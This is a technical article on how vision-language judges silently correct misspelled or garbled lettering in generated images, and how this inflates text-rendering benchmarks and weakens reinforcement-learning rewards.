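# Vision-language judges that read misspelled or garbled text in generated images as correct

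## How lettering in generated images is scored, and how a misreading raises the score

A text-to-image generator is a model that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Many prompts ask for words inside the picture, such as a shop name, a poster headline or a bottle label. Generators often misspell these words or draw shapes that aren't real letters. Checking millions of pictures by eye is impractical, so developers have a second model read the lettering and convert the result into a score. They use the score to rank generators on benchmarks and as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored highly.

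The second model is often a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input. A VLM has learned from text how words are normally spelled, and that knowledge can override what the image shows. Given a café sign that reads COFFEF, it may report COFFEE. The generator then gets full marks for a word it misspelled, and training on the score reinforces the misspelling.

Here, a judge is a model whose output developers use to score a generated image, and a reader is any system that turns the lettering in an image into a string of characters. Readers include optical character recognition (OCR) engines. Some OCR engines recognise character shapes, while newer ones are vision-language models specialised for transcription, so a benchmark labelled "OCR" may still use a language model.

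### Why generators misspell

Much of the misspelling in generated images starts in the text encoder, a language model that converts the prompt into the numbers that steer the picture. Most language models split text into tokens, chunks that often cover a whole common word, and look up each token by an ID number. The ID for "coffee" carries no information about the word's letters. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022) called such encoders character-blind and reported a spelling test in which a model received a word and had to output its letters one by one. With its weights frozen, T5-XXL, the character-blind encoder used in the image generator Imagen, spelled only 66% of the most common English words correctly. ByT5-XXL, an encoder that takes in text byte by byte, spelled 98% correctly.

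They then trained image generators that differed only in the text encoder. The byte-level encoders raised spelling accuracy by more than 25 percentage points on the most frequent words and by more than 30 on the rarest. Some of the character-blind models' mistakes can be traced to the encoder. When asked for irregular past tenses such as "fought", these models added a regular ending ("fighted") in 11% of samples, while the byte-level models never did.

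A better encoder did not eliminate all errors. Dropped, repeated, merged and misshapen letters appeared with every encoder the team tried, which points to the part of the generator that draws the image. *Residual Decoder Adapter* (2026) distinguishes two sources of such failures in generators that build an image from a sequence of visual tokens. Very small characters may receive the wrong token, losing detail that later stages cannot recover, or the generator may itself produce a letter with a faulty structure. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) reports that corrupted layouts, blur and invented wording grow more severe as the requested text gets longer.

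The best current systems render text far better than those of 2022. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) lists English scores for the generator SenseNova-U1.5 of 98.80 out of 100 on LongText-Bench, which asks for long passages, and 94.80 on CVTG-2K, which asks for several separate texts in one picture. The older Qwen-Image scores 94.30 and 82.88. These figures need some care because both benchmarks rely on models that read the text and, according to *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), miss flaws in letter shapes. The mistakes a strong generator still makes are probably small ones, which are the easiest to misread as correct.

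### Three kinds of error

The mistakes fall into three kinds, and a judge may catch one and miss another.

Near-miss spellings consist of well-formed letters in the wrong combination, such as COFFEF for COFFEE. Liu, Garrette and colleagues collected examples including "accomidate", "Torondo", "stoping" and "locaate". A literal reader catches all of these, but a reader with a strong language prior, meaning an expectation of what the text should say before it looks at the image, may report the dictionary word.

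Malformed characters have missing, extra, fused or warped strokes, such as an E with four arms or two Fs that share a stem. Zhu and colleagues attribute such anomalies to blurring, warping, missing strokes or redundant marks. Even a perfectly literal reader cannot record these flaws by transcription alone, because it outputs ordinary characters, and none of them stands for an E with four arms. The reader has to output E, output some other letter, or leave the character out. If it outputs E, the string matches the requested wording exactly and the flaw does not affect the score.

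The third kind is nonsense or missing text, where the generator draws strings that resemble no word or omits the sign altogether. It is the easiest kind to catch because there is little for a reader to correct. But Zhu and colleagues found that OCR engines and VLMs, besides correcting flawed letters, often skip blurred or distorted regions as if they held no text. Whether skipping raises the score depends on what the generator was supposed to draw there. If the prompt requested the skipped word, it counts as missing and all its characters count as errors. Skipped background gibberish that the prompt did not request is not penalized, although a literal reader would have counted every stray character as an error.

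### Three ways to use a VLM as judge

In blind transcription, the VLM is given the image and told to transcribe it, without seeing the prompt. Ordinary code then compares the transcription with the requested wording. For *Mage-Flow* (2026), an image generation and editing model, the transcribing model receives only the picture and the instruction "OCR:". *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the generator Ideogram 4, where a VLM transcribes all visible text without access to the prompt. Hiding the prompt removes the most direct hint about the expected answer, but the picture still contains others. A café front with tables and cups makes COFFEE likely, and so do the letters C-O-F-F.

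Checking against the requested wording means giving the VLM both the image and that text and asking whether they agree. The answer may be yes or no, or a grade. This is convenient because it takes only one call, needs no rules for line breaks or word order, and lets the same question cover placement and style. However, the question gives the judge the wording it is supposed to read from the image independently. Zhu and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark for using the model Qwen2.5-VL directly as evaluator, citing hallucination and inaccuracy.

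It is also possible to score an image without any transcription or verdict, by measuring how much probability the VLM assigns to the prompt given the image. Developers feed the prompt to the model as if the model had written it, and read off the probability of each token in turn. For a prompt of T tokens w₁ … w_T, a typical score is the average log-probability:

score = (1/T) × Σ log P(w_t | image, w₁ … w_{t−1})

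An image that fits the prompt should make the prompt's tokens more probable and raise the score. The model doesn't output a transcription, so nobody can check which letters it detected in the image. Some tokens are also easy to predict from the preceding words alone. For example, HOUSE is a reasonable guess after COFFEE, even without the image. Misspelling such a word in the image may barely change the score.

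### Edit distance and the basic reward

When a reader does return a string, the usual comparison is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. *POCA* (2026), which presents a training method for lettering, defines it as the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. A computer finds it by filling in a grid. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j characters of the other. Then D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, since the only way to reach an empty string is to delete everything, and every other cell takes the cheapest of three options:

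D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ]

where c is 0 if the two current characters match and 1 if they differ. The bottom-right cell holds the answer. COFFEF lies one substitution from COFFEE. COFEFE lies two edits away, because swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two changes.

Dividing by length makes short and long texts comparable. The common reward is

S = 1 − (edit distance / length of the requested wording)

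so that a perfect transcription scores 1 and each wrong letter costs the same fraction. S can fall below zero when the reader finds a lot of surplus text, and some systems cut it off there. *POCA* divides by the longer of the two strings instead, which keeps the value between 0 and 1 without a cut-off and is gentler on surplus text. Suppose a reader returns COFFEE HOUSE OPEN where the prompt requested only the first two words. Ignoring spaces, the four extra letters give 1 − 4/11 = 0.636 under the common reward and 1 − 4/15 = 0.733 under the other. Papers also disagree about direction: *POCA* uses the abbreviation NED for the normalised distance, where 0 is perfect, while elsewhere the same three letters stand for the similarity, where 1 is perfect.

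*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, holds that one wrong letter makes the output unacceptable, which seems right for a shop sign. The argument for partial credit is about training. *POCA* rejects an exact-match reward because it would return zero for nearly everything a weak generator draws, leaving the generator nothing to learn from. Zhang and Liu (2026) report supporting figures in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* They asked an untrained base model for 200 strings, 32 times each, and for 42 of the strings none of the 32 images read back correctly. In most batches for such a prompt, an exact-match reward would give every image zero.

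Partial credit makes the difference in reward between a correct sign and a near-miss very small. One wrong letter in eleven lowers the reward by 0.091, and one in fifty lowers it by 0.02. Even that difference disappears when the model reading the sign mistakes the wrong letter for the correct one.

Averaging an edit-based reward also makes reported accuracy higher than the share of signs that are fully correct. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts of the form "A sign that says …" and reported that text accuracy, measured as the average reward over images, rose from 59% to 92%. When Zhang and Liu tested the released model on their 200 prompts and counted only verbatim matches, the rate rose from 19% to 64%. The improvement is large on either measure. Scores also depend on whether errors are counted by character or by word.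 *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* found that one generator had a fairly low character error rate but a higher word error rate, since a single wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error.

### What a misreading does to training

Preference scores, which come from models that predict which picture people would like better, are not enough to train an image generator to render text well. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) added an OCR reward because a plausible-looking image may still contain missing, duplicated or malformed text. *TextRefine* (2026) lists Seedream 2.0, Seedream 3.0, X-Omni and BLIP3o-NEXT among the systems trained with OCR rewards.

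A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, traces to the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. Liu, Liu and colleagues adapted it to image generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step. Their version adds a little fresh randomness at each step, so that one prompt yields a group of different images and the algorithm can compute how likely each step was. Each image then gets an advantage:

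advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of the steps that led to images with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. A penalty on drift from the original model limits these changes.

If a faulty reader adds the same amount to every reward in the group, subtracting the mean cancels the error and training is unaffected. Training suffers when the reader adds more to the rewards of bad images than of good ones. Correcting misspellings while reading has this effect, because it raises the reward for a misspelled sign but not for a correctly spelled one.

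An invented example shows the size of the effect. The prompt requests COFFEE HOUSE, which has eleven letters without the space, and the generator draws a group of four images. Real groups are larger; the released Flow-GRPO models used 24. One reader transcribes every sign literally. The other reads the second and third signs as COFFEE HOUSE but transcribes the fourth, which is further from the requested text, literally. Each advantage below is the image's score minus the group mean, before division by the standard deviation.

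| Lettering in the image | Edit distance | S, literal reader | Advantage | S, rewriting reader | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COFFEE HOUSE | 0 | 1 | +0.136 | 1 | +0.068 |
| COFFEF HOUSE | 1 | 0.909 | +0.045 | 1 | +0.068 |
| COFEFE HOUSE | 2 | 0.818 | −0.045 | 1 | +0.068 |
| CQFFFE HOVSE | 3 | 0.727 | −0.136 | 0.727 | −0.205 |

With the literal reader, the correct image scores 0.136 above the group mean, three times as far above it as COFFEF HOUSE, and training pushes COFEFE HOUSE down. With the rewriting reader, all three images receive the same advantage of +0.068, so training reinforces both misspellings as strongly as the correct sign. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, does not fix this. Switching from the literal to the rewriting reader then lowers the correct image's advantage from 1.34 to 0.58 and raises those of the two misspellings from 0.45 and −0.45 to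 the same 0.58.

The literal reader also gives COFFEF HOUSE a small positive push, because partial credit puts it above the average of a poor group. This stops as the generator improves, because the group mean rises above the score of a sign with one wrong letter. The rewriting reader already gives that sign a score of 1, so the sign never falls below the mean. Once every image in a group is either right or close enough for the rewriting reader to correct, every reward equals 1, every advantage is zero, and the group provides no training signal favoring COFFEE over COFFEF.

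Zhang and Liu describe how, as such training continues, more and more of the generator's random starting points lead to the images that scored best in their group, until in the limit all of them do. If the judge scores a misspelled sign among the best, the generator could settle on the misspelling. Their paper does not test this case, since the same judge supplied the reward and evaluated the results, and no person checked the images. The 64% rate of verbatim matches is therefore subject to any errors the judge makes.

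### What a misreading does to a benchmark

Many judges return only pass or fail, and then a short formula gives the damage. Let p be the true share of images with correct lettering. Let r be the false-rejection rate, the share of correct images that the judge fails, and a the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong images that it passes. The judge passes a correct image with probability 1 − r and a wrong one with probability a, so

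measured pass rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

As an illustration, suppose a generator renders the text correctly in 60% of images (p = 0.6), and the judge rejects 2% of the correct images (r = 0.02) and accepts 50% of the wrong ones (a = 0.5). The measured rate is then 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.788, about 19 percentage points too high, even though the judge rarely rejects a correct image.

The same judge also makes progress look smaller. If the generator improves from 0.6 to 0.9, the measured rate rises from 0.788 to 0.932, so a true gain of 30 points shows up as about 14. The inflation shrinks as the generator improves because there are fewer wrong images to accept. With these values it reaches zero when p is about 0.96. Above that, the rare false rejections outnumber the false acceptances, and the measured rate falls slightly below the true one.

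A judge's false-acceptance rate depends on which mistakes the generator makes, and this can change rankings. Suppose a second generator gets 70% of signs right, and its failures are mostly nonsense strings, of which the judge accepts only 5%. Its measured rate is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.701. The first generator gets only 60% right, but it ranks higher with a score of 0.788 because the judge accepts half of its near-miss spellings. These numbers are also invented, but the mechanism requires only that the judge accept near-misses more often than gibberish, which a strong language prior would cause.

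OCR scoring of generated lettering goes back at least to DrawText, a benchmark that Liu, Garrette and colleagues published in 2022. They put single words into the prompt *A sign with the word "…" written on it*, ran Google's Cloud Vision OCR on the resulting images, and passed an image only if the whole string matched, ignoring case. When they checked 128 verdicts by hand, all 64 passes were correct, but 34% of the rejections for one generator and 9% for another were of correct signs.

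When a is near zero, the formula reduces to p(1 − r), so the measured rate understates the generator's true rate. The 34% is a share of the rejected images, whereas r is a share of the correct ones, so the two differ. If an engine passed 80% of images and a third of its rejections were mistaken, the true rate would be about 87% and r about 8%. The sample was small, and 64 passes with no false acceptances cannot rule out a false-acceptance rate of a few per cent among passed images. In this sample, though, the engine's only errors were rejections of correct signs, often because the text was too small to detect.

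VLM readers tend to silently rewrite imperfect text. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) attributes this to the same language priors that make these models strong readers. In *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues altered characters in printed Greek and Arabic. All five VLMs they tested strayed further from the displayed text than either of two traditional OCR systems.

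## Readers given documents with deliberately misspelled words

Two papers from the same group at Amazon are titled *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*. The earlier one covers seven models and 1,706 English documents, and a larger follow-up came out in July 2026. The researchers put wrong letters into some words of ordinary text, without using an image generator, and had models transcribe the pages. Because they knew which letters each page contained, they could count how often a model returned the usual spelling instead.

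### How the earlier test works

The documents come from READoc, a benchmark whose texts are available in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple symbols for headings and lists. The researchers used 891 documents from arXiv, an archive of scientific papers, and 815 from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They altered words in the Markdown, rendered the result as page images and treated the altered text as the right answer, so a model gets full marks only if it copies the misspellings. They did not alter very common words or words of fewer than four letters. On average, they altered 167 of the 1,361 words in an arXiv document (about 12%) and 56 of the 697 words in a GitHub document (8%).

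Each document comes in four copies. The first is the unaltered baseline. The second replaces every letter of an altered word with a random one ("standard" becomes "xkpmewqi"). The third scrambles the word but keeps its first and last letters in place ("sdanartd"). The fourth replaces some letters with similar-looking ones ("stsnbard"), which is the closest of the three alterations to a misspelling like COFFEF on a café sign.

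Each model was told to convert the page to Markdown without adding any text. The prompt did not mention misspellings, because the researchers wanted to see what the models do by default.

The models fell into three classes. The general-purpose VLMs were two sizes of Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters. The VLMs specialised for transcription were DeepSeek-OCR 2, GLM-OCR, MinerU 2.5 and PaddleOCR-VL-1.5. The only traditional system was Tesseract, a long-established OCR engine.

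### Why the word score falls further than the character score

The paper reports two scores. One is edit similarity, which counts characters. The other, F1, counts words. It combines precision P, the share of the model's words that match the page, with recall R, the share of the page's words that the model returned:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a passage of 100 words and 600 characters has two letters swapped in each of 12 words, a model that restores the correct spelling of all 12 gets 24 characters wrong, and edit similarity falls by 4 points. But 12 of its 100 words fail to match, so precision and recall both drop to 0.88 and F1 falls by 12 points. The larger Qwen model's results on arXiv pages with similar-letter swaps are similar, with edit similarity falling by 3.08 points and F1 by 12.44.

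The researchers take the gap between the two scores as a sign that the model prefers real words. On its own, this is weak evidence, since any reader that gets one or two letters wrong per word would produce the same gap. The gap still matters when choosing a reader, because a comparison that reports only character similarity will make a model that rewrites misspelled words look almost faithful.

### How much each model loses

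The table gives the change in F1 on arXiv documents from each model's baseline, in percentage points. For the similar-letter copies, the last column gives the share of a model's errors on altered words in which it returned the original, correctly spelled word.

| Model | Class | Random letters | Scrambled | Similar letters | Errors that restore the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General VLM | −9.88 | −11.38 | −14.18 | 64.44% |
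| Qwen3-VL-235B | General VLM | −1.91 | −6.48 | −12.44 | 80.16% |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | OCR-specialised VLM | −4.71 | −8.71 | −8.49 | 37.87% |
| MinerU 2.5 | OCR-specialised VLM | −2.20 | −3.15 | −7.64 | 49.56% |
| PaddleOCR-VL | OCR-specialised VLM | +0.39 | −0.37 | −2.90 | 62.75% |
| GLM-OCR | OCR-specialised VLM | +0.52 | +0.23 | −1.63 | 66.33% |
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | −0.82 | +0.35 | −0.18 | 14.72% |

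Tesseract's score hardly changes, but it starts from a lower baseline (88.96, against 92.64 for the larger Qwen model). GLM-OCR starts at 91.66 and still scores about 90 after the similar-letter swaps, the highest accuracy on those pages. Losses are mostly smaller on GitHub documents, as expected with fewer altered words. For similar-letter swaps, they range from 0.55 points for Tesseract to 7.04 for Qwen3-VL-4B.

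Both Qwen models lost surprisingly many points on similar letters. If every word counts equally, a model that got all the altered words on an average arXiv page wrong would lose about 12 points. Both models lost slightly more than that, which suggests that they also misread words that nobody had altered. The July version of *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* measured this directly. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.40% of words on clean pages. On pages with scrambled words, it misread 2.93% of the correctly spelled words, about seven times as many. Tesseract's error rate rose from 0.40% to 0.57%. If the same thing happens on a generated poster, the generator could lose points for correct words because another word was garbled.

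The follow-up tested 15 systems on 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean, with about 5% of the characters on each page altered. It measured word error rate, which is the number of inserted, missing and substituted words as a percentage of the words on the page. In English, scrambling and letter swaps raised this rate by at most 0.72 points for the two traditional engines and by up to 6.90 points for InternVL3.5-4B, a general-purpose vision-language model. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception among the general-purpose models, with a rise of at most 0.23 points.

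The researchers conclude that traditional engines suffer least and general VLMs most in all three languages, but their figures include exceptions. Qwen3-VL-4B got no worse on Chinese pages, and Tesseract lost more than most of the VLMs on Korean pages with random letters. The specialised models also ranked differently than in the earlier paper. PaddleOCR-VL, which scrambling barely affected there, lost 3.19 points to it in the follow-up, more than the general-purpose GPT-5.4-mini. An OCR model's good result on one set of documents therefore may not hold on another.

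### Shares of errors and shares of words

The last column of the table gives the percentage of a model's errors on altered words in which it returned the original word, not the percentage of all altered words that it restored. GLM-OCR and Qwen3-VL-4B have similar percentages, 66.33% and 64.44%, but GLM-OCR made far fewer errors. It lost 1.63 points of F1, while Qwen3-VL-4B lost 14.18.

The earlier paper blurs this distinction when it cites Tesseract's results on scrambled and random words as proof that the engine always transcribes them correctly. Tesseract did make mistakes on these words. On arXiv pages, 0% of its errors restored the original word and practically 100% produced something else.

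In the follow-up, Qwen3-VL-4B got 3.95% of the scrambled words wrong when it transcribed whole pages, and 31.33% of those errors restored the original word, which implies that it restored about 1.2% of all scrambled words. The rate was higher when the researchers highlighted a single word on the page and asked the model for that word alone. It then restored 4.9% of the scrambled words and 6.0% of those with similar-letter swaps, and copied 69.2% and 62.8% exactly. Asking for one word is closer to reading a shop sign, so the higher figures are probably more relevant.

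The model also restored short words more often than long ones. In the highlighted-word test, it restored between 7.6% and 10.0% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3.2% of those with seven, and none with eight or more. These rates are based on only 20 restored words, so the exact cut-off is doubtful. But signs and labels contain many short words, such as COFFEE, which is within the four-to-six-letter range.

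### Which misspellings models restore

Models restore a word most often when the misspelling looks like the word it replaces. On arXiv pages, the larger Qwen model returned the original word in 80.16% of its errors on similar-letter swaps, 69.04% of its errors on scrambled words and 0.66% of its errors on random strings. Five of the six VLMs show the same order, while DeepSeek-OCR 2 has a higher share for scrambled words than for similar-letter swaps.

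Some restorations of misspelled words have nothing to do with language. If an "a" is replaced with a letter that looks like it, a model that confuses the two may still report "a" and restore the original word by accident. This is probably why 14.72% of Tesseract's errors on similar letters were restorations. Scrambled words are better evidence of a language prior, because confusing similar letters cannot put a shuffled word back in order. On arXiv pages, Tesseract restored none of the scrambled words, while restorations made up 18% to 69% of the VLMs' errors.

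Random strings give the model no obvious word to restore, which supports the assumption in the earlier ranking example that a judge accepts near-misses more readily than gibberish. But when a model reads a garbled string as a real word, it does not always choose the original. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-OCR read "ayreadl" as "already", but read "eepetadr", a shuffled "repeated", as "expected". The Amazon researchers would count "expected" as an error that matches neither the misspelled nor the original word. A generator prompted for "repeated" would gain little from this misreading, since the transcription still differs from the requested word.

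The larger Qwen model restored the original word in a larger share of its errors than the smaller one did, on both document sets and for both similar and scrambled letters. It also made fewer errors, so it did not necessarily restore more words. Multiplying the loss in F1 by the share of restorations gives a crude estimate of about 10 points for the larger model and 9 for the smaller with similar letters on arXiv pages, and 4.5 and 6.2 with scrambled words. Developers cannot count on a bigger model to read more literally, since when the follow-up tested Qwen models from 0.8 to 30 billion parameters, the damage from altered words was smallest at 2 billion, largest at 4 billion and in between for the bigger ones.

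### Asking for the correction outright

*Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* (Liang and Zhang, 2025) tested whether models can find and correct spelling mistakes in images. Its benchmark, ReViCo, mixes images found online that contain real spelling errors in English or Chinese with error-free images. The prompt told the model to check every word and list each misspelling with its correction, or to answer that there was no error.

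GPT-4o found an error in only 48.1% of the images that had one, although 98.7% of the images it flagged did contain an error. It fully corrected 26.4% of the faulty images. Liang and Zhang also gave 100 images, half of them with errors, to two people, a native speaker of each language. These two readers judged 92% of the images correctly and fully corrected 41 of the 50 faulty ones. GPT-4o corrected 16, the most of any model compared. Two people are a small sample, but the gap is wide. A judge that accepted every image in which GPT-4o found no error would wrongly accept about 52% of the faulty images in this set. GPT-4o is an old model, and these are everyday images rather than generated ones, so the figure may not apply to current judges.

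Models may fail when asked to correct misspellings partly because they silently rewrite them. Silent rewriting requires only the familiar word, but to list COFFEF with its correction, a model has to hold on to the wrong letters long enough to compare them with the right ones. If it has already read the sign as COFFEE, it has no mistake to report and answers that the text is fine.

Liang and Zhang did not test that explanation, and it cannot account for every failure. Some of the errors they studied are real words in the wrong place, such as "tongues" for "tongs" on a bakery sign, and a model can read such a word correctly without noticing the mistake. In images with several mistakes, the model they examined sometimes corrected one and overlooked another.

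Most models improved when the prompt told them to transcribe the text before correcting it. The F1 score for correcting individual words rose from 33.1 to 45.0 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, but fell from 6.0 to 1.2 for the smallest Qwen model. The larger models must therefore have kept at least some of the misspellings in their transcriptions, since a fully repaired transcription would have left nothing to correct.

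### From pages to signs

The Amazon tests use long pages of clean, regular type, whereas a generated sign may have three words in a decorative font, with a picture around them that hints at the wording. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) came closer to such signs in *When VLMs Trust Context*, which uses 781 scenes drawn by an image generator. Each contains one deliberately misspelled word, such as "dolphiin" on a sign beside a dolphin. They kept only scenes in which the misspelling was legible without its surroundings, so the letters are well formed, unlike many that generators produce by accident.

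Each model had to return only the text inside a red rectangle. The 15 models returned the usual spelling for 8.45% to 58.51% of the images, with a mean of 26.35%. These are shares of all 781 images, so blind transcription by these models would pass the misspelled signs as correct at the same rates. Cheng and colleagues chose scenes that would provoke this mistake, so the rates on ordinary generated signs could be lower.

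Gemini 3 Flash never restored a scrambled word in the Amazon follow-up's English pages, but it returned the usual spelling for 11.01% of the targets in these scenes, so a model that reads documents faithfully evidently may not do the same with signs. The surroundings account for some of the difference. When Cheng and colleagues covered everything outside the rectangle with grey, the rate fell by 6.5 to 20.1 points for all four models they tried.

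Model size also has a clearer effect here than in the Amazon results. Among the versions of Qwen3-VL that answer without a reasoning stage, the share of targets copied exactly stayed between 61% and 62% at 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. The share returned in the usual spelling rose from 19.46% to 27.53% and then to 32.39%, while other errors fell from 18.31% to 6.40%. This shift is bad for scoring generated images, because a random misreading at least leaves an odd transcription that someone may notice.

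### Telling the model to copy literally

The prompts in these transcription tests did not include an instruction to keep spelling mistakes. The follow-up to *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* tested two models with a prompt that warned of possible typos and scrambled words and instructed them to transcribe everything as it appears and "not correct or fix any words". With this prompt, the increase in word error rate caused by altered words shrank by roughly 30% to 50%. For Qwen3-VL-4B on scrambled text, the increase fell from 2.04 points to 1.07.

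The improvement was smaller than it appears from these numbers, because the same instruction made the models slightly worse on clean pages. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on clean pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%. Including this baseline error, its total error rate on scrambled pages fell from 2.33% to 1.73%, a reduction of about a quarter. Turning on the models' reasoning mode added little, and neither model produced any reasoning when it was on.

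*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) describes a student who wrote 3 + 2 = 6. GPT-4.1-mini silently corrected the sum in one of three transcriptions. When the researchers told the model not to correct errors or typos, it stopped doing so in repeated runs, though they warn that unwanted corrections cannot be ruled out. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026) also found that some models corrected students' mistakes while transcribing them.

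Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, gave models scans of typewritten documents from the Uruguayan dictatorship and explicitly prompted them to preserve the original spelling and not to invent missing text. Some VLMs corrected misspellings anyway, but inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode corrected "avejas" but left "permamentes" as it was. The paper gives a handful of examples but no rate for such corrections.

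DocTR, a traditional OCR engine, did not appear to correct spelling on these scans, but it misread more letters than Qwen 3.6 with reasoning. Its median character error rate was 5.74%, compared with 1.72% for Qwen.

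## Why a model reports a familiar word instead of the letters shown

A vision-language model writes its transcription piece by piece, and the probability of each piece depends on both the picture and what usually comes next in text. It has no separate step that reads the letters first and then corrects the spelling.

### From picture to transcription

Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, describe the design that most current VLMs share. A visual encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns them into vectors, which are lists of numbers describing what each patch looks like. A small connecting network converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for text tokens. The language model then receives one long sequence, with the image vectors first and the instruction after them. From this sequence it computes a probability for every token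 in its vocabulary:

P(next token | image, instruction, text written so far)

The decoder is autoregressive, meaning that each token it outputs becomes part of the next input. Under the simplest rule, greedy decoding, it outputs the most probable token at each step until it produces a stop signal. A token can be probable because the image patches show it or because the preceding text makes it likely, and the transcription looks the same in both cases.

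### How an expectation outweighs a legible letter

Suppose a sign reads COFFEF. The model has written COFFE and has to choose between E and F. Bayes' rule splits the odds into a part that comes from the image and a part that comes from the text:

P(E | image, text) / P(F | image, text) = [P(image | E, text) / P(image | F, text)] × [P(E | text) / P(F | text)]

In this example with invented numbers, an image shows COFFEF. After COFFE, the text alone makes E 1,000 times as likely as F. The last letter is a fairly clear F, so the image is 100 times as likely if the letter is F as if it is E. The model still prefers E by 10 to 1. If the F is blurred and the image favours it by only 5 to 1, the model prefers E by 200 to 1. At the end of a random string, the text favours neither letter, so the model prefers the clear F by 100 to 1. This fits the Amazon results, in which models restored far more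 near-misses than random strings.

Tokenization adds to the problem. "Coffee" often has its own token, but the model has to assemble "coffef" from fragments. Suppose the first token is "coffee" with probability 0.40, "coff" with 0.35 and "cof" with 0.25, and that both fragments would lead to the misspelling. The misspelling then has a total probability of 0.60, but greedy decoding outputs "coffee" because neither fragment is more likely on its own. After the model outputs the whole word, the final F in the image can no longer change the spelling.

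Whole-word tokens cannot be the entire explanation. Karamolegkou and colleagues found only 769 tokens in the vocabulary of Qwen3-VL-2B that fit Greek script, so the model must build most Greek words from fragments. When the researchers randomly rearranged the letters on Greek pages, the model's median character error rate still rose by 42.45 percentage points, compared with 6.05 for Tesseract, a traditional OCR engine. Some of that rise may come from difficulty with unfamiliar letter sequences rather than from a tendency to report real words.

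A strong language prior usually helps a model read text, since most documents contain few misspellings. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) compares a Qwen model with TrOCR, a dedicated OCR model, on historical print, and reports that Qwen chose plausible words in many visually uncertain cases. Gardella and colleagues point out that OCR benchmarks consist mainly of clean, modern documents, so a higher score may partly reflect better guessing. A developer who picks a judge by its score on such a benchmark may therefore pick a model that is good at guessing words.

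### Scene text that no longer makes sense

Liu, Shu and colleagues studied scene text, meaning lettering on signs, packaging and other objects in photographs. When they edited MOTEL to MMOTEL and PULL to PULLa, the models still answered MOTEL and PULL. The researchers call this semantic hallucination, an answer that makes sense but doesn't match the picture.

TextHalu-Bench tests this more widely, with 1,730 samples from seven public datasets. The samples favour text that a model cannot predict from its knowledge of language, such as isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. Some questions ask what the text says and others ask about its meaning. People reached an F1 score of 96.8. GPT-4o reached 45.3, the highest among the proprietary models, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL reached 48.3. These scores do not measure how often a model substituted a sensible word, because any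 wrong answer lowers the score and many samples are also hard to see, with occluded letters or low contrast. All these models are at least a year old.

The team then looked for the point inside the model where the wrong word takes over. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's result goes to the output stage that assigns probabilities to tokens. For each wrong answer, the researchers found the first token that differed from the correct answer. They passed the internal state of every layer through the output stage and compared the probabilities of the two tokens:

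hallucination score = P(wrong token) / (P(wrong token) + P(correct token))

Certain middle layers were more likely than others to favour the correct token. For these answers, the model apparently detected some evidence of the real letters but did not use it in its final output.

The researchers also measured how much of each layer's attention fell on the text in the image. Attention is how a model draws information from other parts of its input. In two models and three datasets, layers that attended more to the text region had lower hallucination scores. The researchers suggest that attention to the text causes the more faithful reading. A correlation across layers cannot establish this, since both attention and hallucination scores could depend on the layer's depth.

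The proposed correction, which needs no training, tests the idea more directly because it changes the model's computation. A procedure called ZoomText uses the model's own attention to estimate where the lettering is. A second step selects the layer that attends most to that region and mixes its internal state into the last layer's, with weights of 0.1 for the selected layer and 0.9 for the last.

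On TextHalu-Bench, the correction raised Qwen2.5-VL from 48.3 to 53.8, the small model Mini-Monkey from 46.5 to 50.6 and LLaVA-NeXT from 27.9 to 28.5. Mini-Monkey gained only 0.3 points from a prompt telling it to focus on the text regions before answering, and 1.0 from retraining on misleading examples. Completely replacing the last layer's state worked poorly. The gains support the idea that earlier layers hold usable evidence about the letters, but the best corrected model still scored 43 points below people. The method also needs access to a model's internal states, which companies that offer a model only through an online service do not usually provide.

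### Long passages and GlitchText

*PAR* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares the failure to reciting a familiar passage instead of reading it, and introduces a dataset called GlitchText to study it. *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the dataset, describes it as familiar Chinese and English passages with controlled errors, set on a plain background. Without the hints that a scene such as a café front gives, the tendency to report the usual wording has to come from the passage itself.

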